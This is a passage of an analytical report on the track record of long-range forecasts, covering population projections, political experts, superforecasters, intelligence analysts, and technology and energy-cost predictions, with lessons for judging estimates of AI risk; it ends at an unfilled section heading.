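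Long-run population projections have changed quickly as births have fallen. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing. In 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the 2080s. The United Nations (2024) projected 10.2 billion people in 2100, 700 million fewer than it had projected a decade earlier. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. Their model has the population peaking much earlier, at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

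Demographers have theories of why fertility falls as countries develop, but not of where it settles afterwards. Buettner cites a warning from the demographers Vallin and Caselli that projections would become less reliable as more countries completed that fall. Demographers' good record in the late twentieth century may therefore overstate how well they can predict the twenty-first.

### Whether the stated ranges have held

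For most of this period the UN published high and low variants without saying how likely they were. Since 2014 it has also published probabilities, from a statistical model fitted to past trends. *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts* (Keilman, 2020) describes the main test of that model. The model's developers fitted it to data from 1950 to 1990 and used it to predict the next 20 years in 159 countries. The 80% and 95% ranges contained close to 80% and 95% of the outcomes.

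This is good coverage, but the developers already knew what had happened after 1990 when they designed the model. The 159 countries are also not independent cases, since neighbouring countries often share changes in births, deaths and migration. In another test, which covered 40 countries with large HIV epidemics, the ranges were too wide. *Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016) found that the 80% ranges for total population only five years ahead contained the actual figure 97% of the time.

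Keilman also scored forecasts for Norway, the Netherlands and France that researchers had published before the outcomes were known, with mixed results. Two forecasts for Norway were too low from about 2005, because far more workers arrived from eastern Europe than expected after the European Union expanded. The Dutch population was outside the ranges of both forecasts for several years and then moved back inside. The French forecast scored very badly because it started from a population nearly 500,000 too low. Three countries over about two decades are too little evidence to establish how often outcomes fall inside the forecast ranges.

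The width of long-range forecasts depends heavily on who makes them. Keilman compares two 80% ranges for the French population, both made a little under 50 years ahead, and one is 25.7 million people wide while the other is 6.9 million. *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia* (2025) likewise reports more uncertainty about the world population than the UN's model gives, although the central forecasts are similar. Nobody can yet say which widths are right, because the outcomes are decades away.

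The UN's estimate of the probability that the world population will peak this century rose from 30% to 80% in a decade, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. The first figure could still have been well calibrated. If 30% was correct, the chance of a later rise to 80% could have been as high as 37.5%. A peak would have to follow 80% of such rises, and 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3, so any higher chance of a rise would put the original probability of a peak above 30%. But anyone who treated the 30% estimate as settled would have been too confident.

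### Which parts of an AI forecast have momentum

Demographers did well when they could count people already alive and apply rates that changed slowly, but badly when the result depended on decisions people had not yet made, such as whether to have children or move abroad.

Computing power is the part of an AI forecast most like a population total. Companies order chips and start building data centres well before they use them, so an analyst can count much of the next year or two's capacity in advance. The count is less reliable than a count of people, because companies can cancel orders and delay construction. It also stops being useful much sooner, since chips wear out or become obsolete within years and most of the computing power of the 2040s does not exist yet.

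Forecasting how companies will use that capacity, whether governments will restrict it, and whether people will keep control of the resulting systems is more like forecasting fertility. It is harder in one respect, because demographers could learn from decades of recorded births in many countries. Errors also cannot cancel across countries if the outcome is a single event for all of humanity. Averaging many researchers' estimates removes some individual mistakes but leaves any they share. Someone who correctly predicts the supply of chips in 2028 should therefore get more weight on their next forecast of computing power, but very little extra weight on their estimate of the probability of extinction.

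## Political experts, superforecasters and intelligence analysts

Elections, wars and coups depend on decisions that people have not yet made, and demographers found such decisions the hardest thing to predict. Specialists and generalists have often forecast the same political events, so researchers can compare their accuracy directly. Readers of AI risk estimates face a similar choice between specialists, who are AI researchers, and generalists, who are forecasters with a good record on other subjects.

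### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large audit of political experts' predictions and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts over almost twenty years, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). (Some sources give 82,361, probably because they count the probability of each possible answer as a separate prediction.) The experts commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts.

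A typical question offered three possible outcomes, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Most questions were about events one to five years ahead, and experts answered questions both inside and outside their own field.

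Tetlock's book showed that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, and that specialists hardly outperformed people from other fields. The popular summary is that the experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) repeats and calls generally true. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, state that the book did not show this.

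Tetlock called those people from other fields "dilettantes", but they were experts with doctorates answering questions outside their precise area, as Leech and Yagudin point out in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Undergraduates did far worse than either group. Tetlock's study therefore suggests that general education and familiarity with politics helped a good deal, and that further specialisation added little.

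*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that the best human forecasters in the study explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Random guessing would explain none of it, and the better statistical models did much better than even those forecasters.

An expert who knows something but is too confident can score worse than someone who knows nothing. A forecaster who gives each of three outcomes the same probability always gets a Brier score, averaged over the three, of 0.222 (lower is better). An expert who gives 80% to a favourite outcome and 10% to each of the others scores 0.02 when the favourite happens and 0.487 when it does not. If the favourite happens 55% of the time, the expert picks the right outcome far more often than the one time in three expected by chance, but averages 0.23, slightly worse than the forecaster who gave equal odds.

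Overconfidence of this kind was common among Tetlock's experts. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. The gap was about 3 points for short-term questions outside the expert's field and more than 20 points for long-term questions inside it. AI researchers who estimate the risk of extinction are answering a long-term question inside their own field. Overconfidence could make their estimates either too low or too high, since a researcher who says 1% may be too sure that humanity will survive, and one who says 95% may be too sure that it will not.

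Thinking style predicted accuracy better than specialisation did. Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many theories and sources, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory. He borrowed the terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Experts whom journalists frequently consulted did worse than less famous ones, perhaps because the media prefer bold and simple stories. Fame is therefore a poor reason to give someone's AI risk estimate extra weight.

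A later test of teams of social scientists gave similar results. Grossmann and colleagues (2023) gave the teams past data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts over the next year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple rules such as the historical mean, or than the pooled guesses of a sample of the public. Teams did better when they had expertise in the subject, and when they used simpler models.

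None of this justifies ignoring experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock said that using the book to dismiss expert opinion on Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had little practice at stating probabilities and no regular feedback, so their results don't show how well people can forecast politics under better conditions. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, tested this in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, mostly between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

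The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won clearly enough that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after two years. It recruited thousands of volunteers. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. The volunteers were well educated (26% had doctorates), but the project did not choose them for their knowledge of the topics. The questions were meant to be difficult, and IARPA tried to avoid events with a probability below 10% or above 90%.

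The project randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about fifteen, and to receive either an hour of training or none. The training taught them to look for base rates, average several opinions, use statistical models where suitable and watch for overconfidence. The table shows the average confidence in the outcome each forecaster thought most likely, and how often that outcome happened.

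| Conditions | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

The one hour of training mainly made people less overconfident, and its effect lasted through the forecasting year. Teamwork mainly made them more accurate. Even forecasters who worked alone without training were much better calibrated than Tetlock's earlier experts. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular scoring and feedback helped, but they couldn't test this because every forecaster received both. Forecasters with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than newcomers.

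The forecasters were least reliable when they were most certain. They expressed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, and those were right only 84% of the time. Their self-rated expertise on each question also had little relation to their accuracy.

Accuracy improved as events came closer. The average Brier score was 0.14 in the last week of a question and 0.10 on its last day. Moore and colleagues compare the 0.14 with the 0.13 that American weather forecasters achieved when predicting rain for the next day. This comparison somewhat favors the political forecasters, because the news had probably nearly settled many of the questions by the last week.

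Each year the project also placed the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in elite teams and called them superforecasters. They became more accurate the following year, whereas they should have fallen back towards the average if their high scores had been luck, so at least part of their success was skill. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that, on short-range questions, training improved accuracy by 8–12% and selecting superforecasters improved it by 25–40%, though the second figure probably includes some benefit from working in elite teams.

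The project could select people this way only because it had scored them on many questions that resolved quickly. Surveys of AI researchers select people by their publications instead.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy further. The project's best method gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%, a step called extremising. Suppose two advisers both start at 50%, and each then learns a different fact that justifies 70%. Each fact favours the event by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. If the advisers had learned the same fact, the right answer would still be 70%. Extremising therefore helps only when forecasters have different evidence, and it would make a shared mistake worse.

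*Crowd Prediction Systems*, which used data from the same competition, found that small groups of elite forecasters beat larger groups of less accurate ones. Accuracy did not clearly differ between people who bet on outcomes in a prediction market and people who stated their probabilities in teams.

### Why Canadian intelligence analysts did well

Professional analysts can also be well calibrated on their own subjects. Mandel and Barnes audited 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian strategic intelligence unit between 2005 and 2011. Analysts had given each one a probability, and nearly all concerned events within about a year. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

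The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, while assigning every event the overall base rate would have scored 0.240. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Senior analysts were also better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, whereas experience had made no difference among Tetlock's experts.

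The Canadian analysts were underconfident, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident. Events the analysts gave a 75% chance happened closer to 90% of the time. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple correction, which turned 75% into 90% and 25% into 10%, reduced the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to choose it, so it would probably help less with new ones.

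Easier questions may explain part of the analysts' success. IARPA deliberately avoided asking about near-certain events, but an intelligence unit has no reason to avoid them. Mandel also noted in *Policy Options* that someone who is right most of the time has little room to be overconfident. A follow-up, Mandel and Barnes's *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), found that the forecasts in the reports' main conclusions were as good as the rest. This suggests that the analysts had not improved their record by adding trivial forecasts, but it doesn't show that their questions were as hard as IARPA's or Tetlock's.

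Mandel and Barnes also excluded about 20% of the numerical forecasts, because their outcomes were ambiguous, and the 16% of all forecasts that used words such as "could" with no number. Scoring these as uncertain raised the Brier score to no more than 0.097, so the exclusions cannot explain the good results.

The analysts' working conditions offer another explanation. Forecasting was a main part of their job, and their readers had to make decisions. The analysts were most underconfident on important and difficult questions, which fits a professional habit of avoiding overstatement. They also had to put numbers on their verbal judgements for internal use, which reminded them what words such as "likely" meant. The audit cannot separate these influences because it had no comparison group of analysts who worked without them.

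The unit may not be typical either. Most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy (Mandel and Irwin, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, 2021), and a unit that agrees to be scored may be better than most. Still, the result shows that political specialists are not always overconfident. Adjusting every expert forecast towards 50% would have made this unit's forecasts worse.

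### Whether superforecasters beat domain experts

Superforecasters owe much of their reputation to a claim that they beat professional intelligence analysts. In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The claim spread widely, but nobody has published data that show it.

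The nearest evidence on how superforecasters compare with intelligence analysts comes from an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues. They tested the Good Judgment Project against a prediction market in which US intelligence analysts traded on a classified network. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. That method pooled ordinary volunteers with superforecasters, so the study did not test superforecasters alone. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, acknowledge that it has no direct comparison of superforecasters with analysts. This admission goes against the commercial interest of their employer, which sells superforecasters' predictions.

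The comparison also mixed the forecasters' skill with the method of combining their forecasts. The project weighted its volunteers' forecasts by their track records and moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, while the analysts' forecasts came from a market with little trading. When both groups used markets, the volunteers' advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant, according to IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), also by Leech and Yagudin. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The researchers picked the best method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

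The analysts' market may not have measured expertise well, because participants could choose their own questions and nobody knows how many of them forecast outside their specialism. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), Stastny and Lehner compared the market with ordinary intelligence reports. They asked five analysts to read the reports and estimate the probabilities they implied, and found that the market was more accurate than these estimates. Mandel reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019). The five readers' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, were about as accurate as the market (Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188). The probabilities they attributed to the reports were less accurate (0.252) and closely followed their personal views. The study therefore could not show how accurate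 the reports were.

Leech and Yagudin searched for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts and found few. Only one compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, on 217 questions about infectious diseases. The experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, and experts who also had forecasting experience were the most accurate. The experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues.

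Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, have been ahead of experts in some cases and behind them in others. A user gave one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19, while many health experts were playing down the danger. But Metaculus users did not put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine above 50% until mid-February 2022, although US intelligence agencies had been warning of one since early December 2021. Days before the battle for Kyiv, Metaculus users gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

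Leech and Yagudin conclude that the best forecasters probably have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no forecasting training. They also suggest, with only 40% confidence, that expertise may matter more in technical fields such as machine learning. Yagudin helps lead a forecasting group, so their scepticism about the larger claims does not come from hostility to forecasters. A 10% advantage in Brier score on short-range political questions gives very little reason to dismiss AI researchers when they disagree with superforecasters by a factor of ten.

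### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that countries would break up or that their borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues compared domain experts with educated non-specialists and with two simple rules. One rule always gives the actual base rate, which nobody could have known in advance, and the other always gives change a probability of zero. The table shows the Brier scores.

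| Subject and horizon | Experts | Non-specialists | Actual base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

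Expertise clearly helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons. At 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did declare itself a nuclear power and 9% to the cases where it did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists. The experts' score at 25 years was still half that of the base-rate rule. On borders, experts did no better than non-specialists, and both groups' advantage over the base-rate rule fell from about a third at five years to roughly a tenth at 25.

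Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the technical requirements for building a bomb are better understood than the causes of secession. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. The evidence is also thin. The two groups had only 13 and 34 members, who spent about a minute on each country. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' success depends heavily on those cases. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

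Tetlock and colleagues found that experts overestimated nuclear proliferation less than non-specialists did. They had expected experts to exaggerate the dangers they study, since experts may have a professional interest in doing so. Experts' 25-year forecasts of proliferation were too high by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with 6 for non-specialists. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Both groups slightly underestimated how much borders would change. These results do not support automatically lowering a risk estimate because it comes from a specialist in that risk.

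The forecasters were less consistent about how risk builds up over time. If an event has a constant 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. People who gave 10% or more for the first five years mostly gave lower probabilities for longer periods than this formula implies, although proliferation experts came closest to it. Risk may not be constant, so a departure from the formula isn't always a mistake. But it is a reason to check whether people who estimate AI risk over a century have thought about the whole century or only the next few years.

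The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat for the first time since 1945. Proliferation experts put the chance over 25 years at 11% on average, and non-specialists put it at 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon in that period, so the experts scored better. But this is weak evidence that they judged the risk better, since they would have scored worse if someone had used one.

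Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear war than those who thought it robust, with a correlation of 0.77 for the 100-year forecasts. Proliferation experts and non-specialists gave almost the same average probability over that period, 40% and 42%. The experts' better record on which countries would build the bomb therefore does little to narrow the range of estimates for nuclear war by 2097.

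## Long-range technology forecasts and cost estimates

AI risk estimates depend partly on what machines will be able to do decades from now. People have predicted inventions that far ahead for more than a century, and researchers have checked several large collections of their predictions. In most cases, the researchers counted how many predictions came true. They could seldom measure calibration, because the forecasters rarely gave probabilities.

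### Lists of future inventions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?"

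*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The best-rated ones included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while Albright found no other field above 50%. Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, later regraded the list and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close.

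Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the main list. They gave a second list of "less likely" innovations roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five", or 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put every innovation on the main list above 83%. If they gave each innovation on that list a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. This reading is disputable because Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

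Military forecasts did better in a later audit. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements about ground warfare, nearly all for the year 2020. The statements came from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields, mostly as 0 (false) or 1 (true). The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

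The average is high partly because the test was lenient. A technology counted as available if any country had a fully tested prototype, sold it, or used it even experimentally. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". The scientists judged the forecasts about two years before the deadline, which, if anything, would have lowered the average.

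Forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets were the lowest-scoring group, with an average of 0.50. The group's nine statements include two pairs of near-opposites from different authors. One author expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another expected none, and they disagreed in much the same way about lasers. One forecast in each pair was almost certain to be right, so we can learn little from these four statements about the forecasters' skill as a group.

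A larger weakness, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they counted only technologies that somebody had predicted. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten modest inventions but missed the most important one of the period would score 100%. The audit of Kahn and Wiener has the same weakness. This weakness matters for AI risk because a danger may come from a capability that nobody predicted.

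*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared the oldest collection of predictions, made by Americans in that period, with what followed, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was not related to it. Predictions about a technology's effects, which is the kind of prediction an AI risk estimate makes, were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

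### Dates and methods

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) also checked whether forecasters got the timing right, which a list of inventions expected "by 2000" can't show. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, commissioned the study and chose the source documents. Mullins and colleagues at Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the RAND Corporation. They could check 435 of the forecasts.

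A forecast with a single date counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, this meant any time from 1997 to 2003. By this rule 35% of all the forecasts were correct, including 37% of the 128 about technology. The success rate varied with the forecasting method:

| Method | Forecasts checked | Correct |
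|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend by judgement | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Mullins concludes that every method beat uninformed guessing, which has an estimated success rate of 21%. The statistical test does not support this for expert opinion, because it checked only whether methods did worse than guessing, and failing to show that a method is worse does not show that it is better. The experts' success rate was below 21%, although with about 60 forecasts the difference could easily be due to chance. The 21% is also a rough estimate, which assumes that a guesser picks a date at random from the next 36 years and that the event happens within 59 years.

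The gap between 48% and 16% reflects both the forecasting method and the difficulty of the questions, so the table doesn't show that asking experts is a bad method either. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, whose subjects included automation by "high-IQ machines". Half of the numerical trend forecasts came from a UN report on urban and rural populations, which change slowly.

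The success rate hardly changed with the time horizon, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the allowed error was 30% of the horizon, which is three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a 30-year forecast, so the longer forecasts were not as precise. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study from the same research group, did find that accuracy fell as the horizon grew. Kott and Perconti report that 38% to 39% of the forecasts it examined succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% of the longer ones did, even with the same 30% allowance.

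Mullins also reports that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This result covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened, because the others had no date to compare. It therefore omits forecasts of inventions that were expected decades ago and still do not exist, which were plainly too early.

### Futurists and science fiction writers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published long lists of dated predictions and claims that most came true. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to judge 172 predictions about 2009 that Kurzweil made in a 1999 book. Nine volunteers rated 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated only 30% true or weakly true. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct.

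Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) reports that volunteers judged 52% of them flatly false, and that false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. They unanimously rejected five, all about virtual reality or lifelike projections of distant people.

Scores of this kind depend heavily on who does the judging. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu (2022) rated 7% of a list of Kurzweil's predictions correct, where a magazine article had claimed 86% accuracy for the same list. How auditors divide a text into separate predictions also matters. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil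 got half marks even though the only interesting part of his prediction had failed.

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who were not famous for accurate predictions. He asked Arb Research, the group run by Leech and Yagudin, to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction, but not their fiction. The table shows the predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding those Arb judged ambiguous or nearly right.

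| Writer | All correct | Correct on what technology could do | Correct on its economic or cultural side | Correct on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

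In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. All three writers did better at predicting what technology could do (51% correct overall) than how it would interact with the economy or culture (35%). This fits Wise's finding about the effects of technology.

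Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Its scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty in hindsight, by guessing how far it had departed from common opinion at the time. Leaving out ambiguous and nearly correct predictions raises the success rates. Asimov's would fall from 44% to 35% if his 14 such predictions counted as wrong.

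### Whether hit rates measure skill

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for usable records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One, made in 1964, was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The internet could have made that true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check.

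The forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and there is usually no baseline to compare their forecasts with, such as a poll of educated people at the time. Muehlhauser does not accept the random-guess comparison in Mullins's study as a substitute. Informal arguments about long-range forecasting rely on hand-picked examples.

Karnofsky replies that the record looks acceptable. In his view, past futurists often got 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right, and their main fault was overconfidence, which he treats as a separate question from whether their ideas were useful. He also argues that current AI forecasts rest on far more work than novelists' casual remarks. Luu disagrees about the record. Of the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were clear enough to score, none was right more than about 10% of the time.

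Luu chose the futurists without regard to their accuracy, but drew the more accurate forecasters in the same comparison from memory. These included technology executives with deep knowledge of their field and an economist who made very cautious bets. The futurists' low scores are therefore more secure than Luu's explanation that deep knowledge and learning from past errors produce good forecasts.

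Muehlhauser has the better argument about what a hit rate can prove, because a 45% success rate could reflect great skill if the predictions were surprising, or none if they were easy. Karnofsky admits that he judged difficulty by reading the predictions and forming an impression. Still, the examples show that some people foresaw specific technologies decades ahead, so such forecasts are not always worthless. That supports taking a warning about AI seriously, but it doesn't help in choosing between a 2% and a 20% risk, because almost none of these forecasters gave probabilities that anyone could check.

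Comparisons between fields within a single audit are more informative than its overall score, because the same judges apply the same rules to the same forecasters, so strict or lenient marking affects every field. The questions in one field may still have been easier, but Albright found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those in other fields, and Kott and Perconti found the same with different forecasters, periods and judges.

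### Forecasts of energy costs

Cost forecasts avoid several of Muehlhauser's objections because they specify a quantity and a date, and often a range. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compares two ways of making them. The first is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range. The second uses simple statistical models that extend a technology's past fall in cost, either over time or as total production grows.

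Meng and colleagues compared expert and model-based forecasts of technology costs with the costs observed in 2019. Overall, the models' ranges were more likely to contain the observed cost, and their central estimates were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. In the forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. This may be a sign of overprecision, but nobody can confirm that until the 2030 costs are known.

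The models had one advantage over the experts. Meng and colleagues gave the models only data from before each forecast date, but chose them already knowing that the costs of several energy technologies had fallen steadily. The experts had to judge at the time whether costs would keep falling.

Official projections of solar power erred in the same direction. For many years the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, showed annual solar installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising. The agency describes these scenarios as based on stated policies, not as forecasts. Governments later adopted stronger policies, which explains part of the error, but a reader who used the scenarios as forecasts would have repeatedly underestimated growth in solar installations.

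### Where forecasters were too fast or too slow

Forecasters mostly predicted large physical changes, such as undersea colonies, hibernation and travel, too early, and often predicted advances in electronics and solar power too late. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also describes technology forecasts as generally too optimistic, with computers and wireless telephones as exceptions. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found that the integration technologies of the 1980s fell short of forecasts, while in the 1990s firms adopted the internet much faster than expected.

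A high hit rate can hide forecasts that underestimated the pace of change. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that the Hudson Institute expected too much change in nearly every field, and that electronics was the only one where extrapolating past progress from 1966 would have predicted too little. This is compatible with the 80% success rate for computers and communication, because "pervasive business use of computers" by 2000 counts as correct no matter how far the machines exceeded what Kahn and Wiener had imagined.

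Albright suggests that forecasters could have seen a sign in advance, because in computing and communication, capabilities were already rising and costs falling steadily in 1967. Falling costs let more people experiment with a technology, and their improvements lower the cost further. Solar panels fit this description well.

However, a past trend alone does not make a forecast reliable. Kay points out that new materials, transport and pharmacology also had a history of rapid progress in 1966, and that extrapolating it would have predicted far more progress than occurred. Kurzweil made a similar mistake in 2001, when he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that the annual gain would exceed a year within ten years. Luu puts the actual gain at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of the acceleration that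 Kurzweil's prediction required.

Albright also proposed the explanation after seeing which forecasts had succeeded. Kott and Perconti's results support the difference between fields, but Kott and Perconti did not measure earlier cost trends, and they call the reasons for the difference "far from obvious". The subject area is an unreliable guide too. Experts in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, although both are energy technologies like solar. Early AI researchers expected human-level AI much too soon, although AI depends on computing.

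The most useful early sign that experts may be underestimating progress is a cost or capability that has been measured for years and is still improving steadily. If experts expect the trend to slow down but give no specific reason, readers have some grounds for expecting faster progress than they do. This applies more to the price of computing than to the consequences of AI, and it doesn't show whether experts' estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low.

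## How often sudden breaks occur and how often experts foresee them

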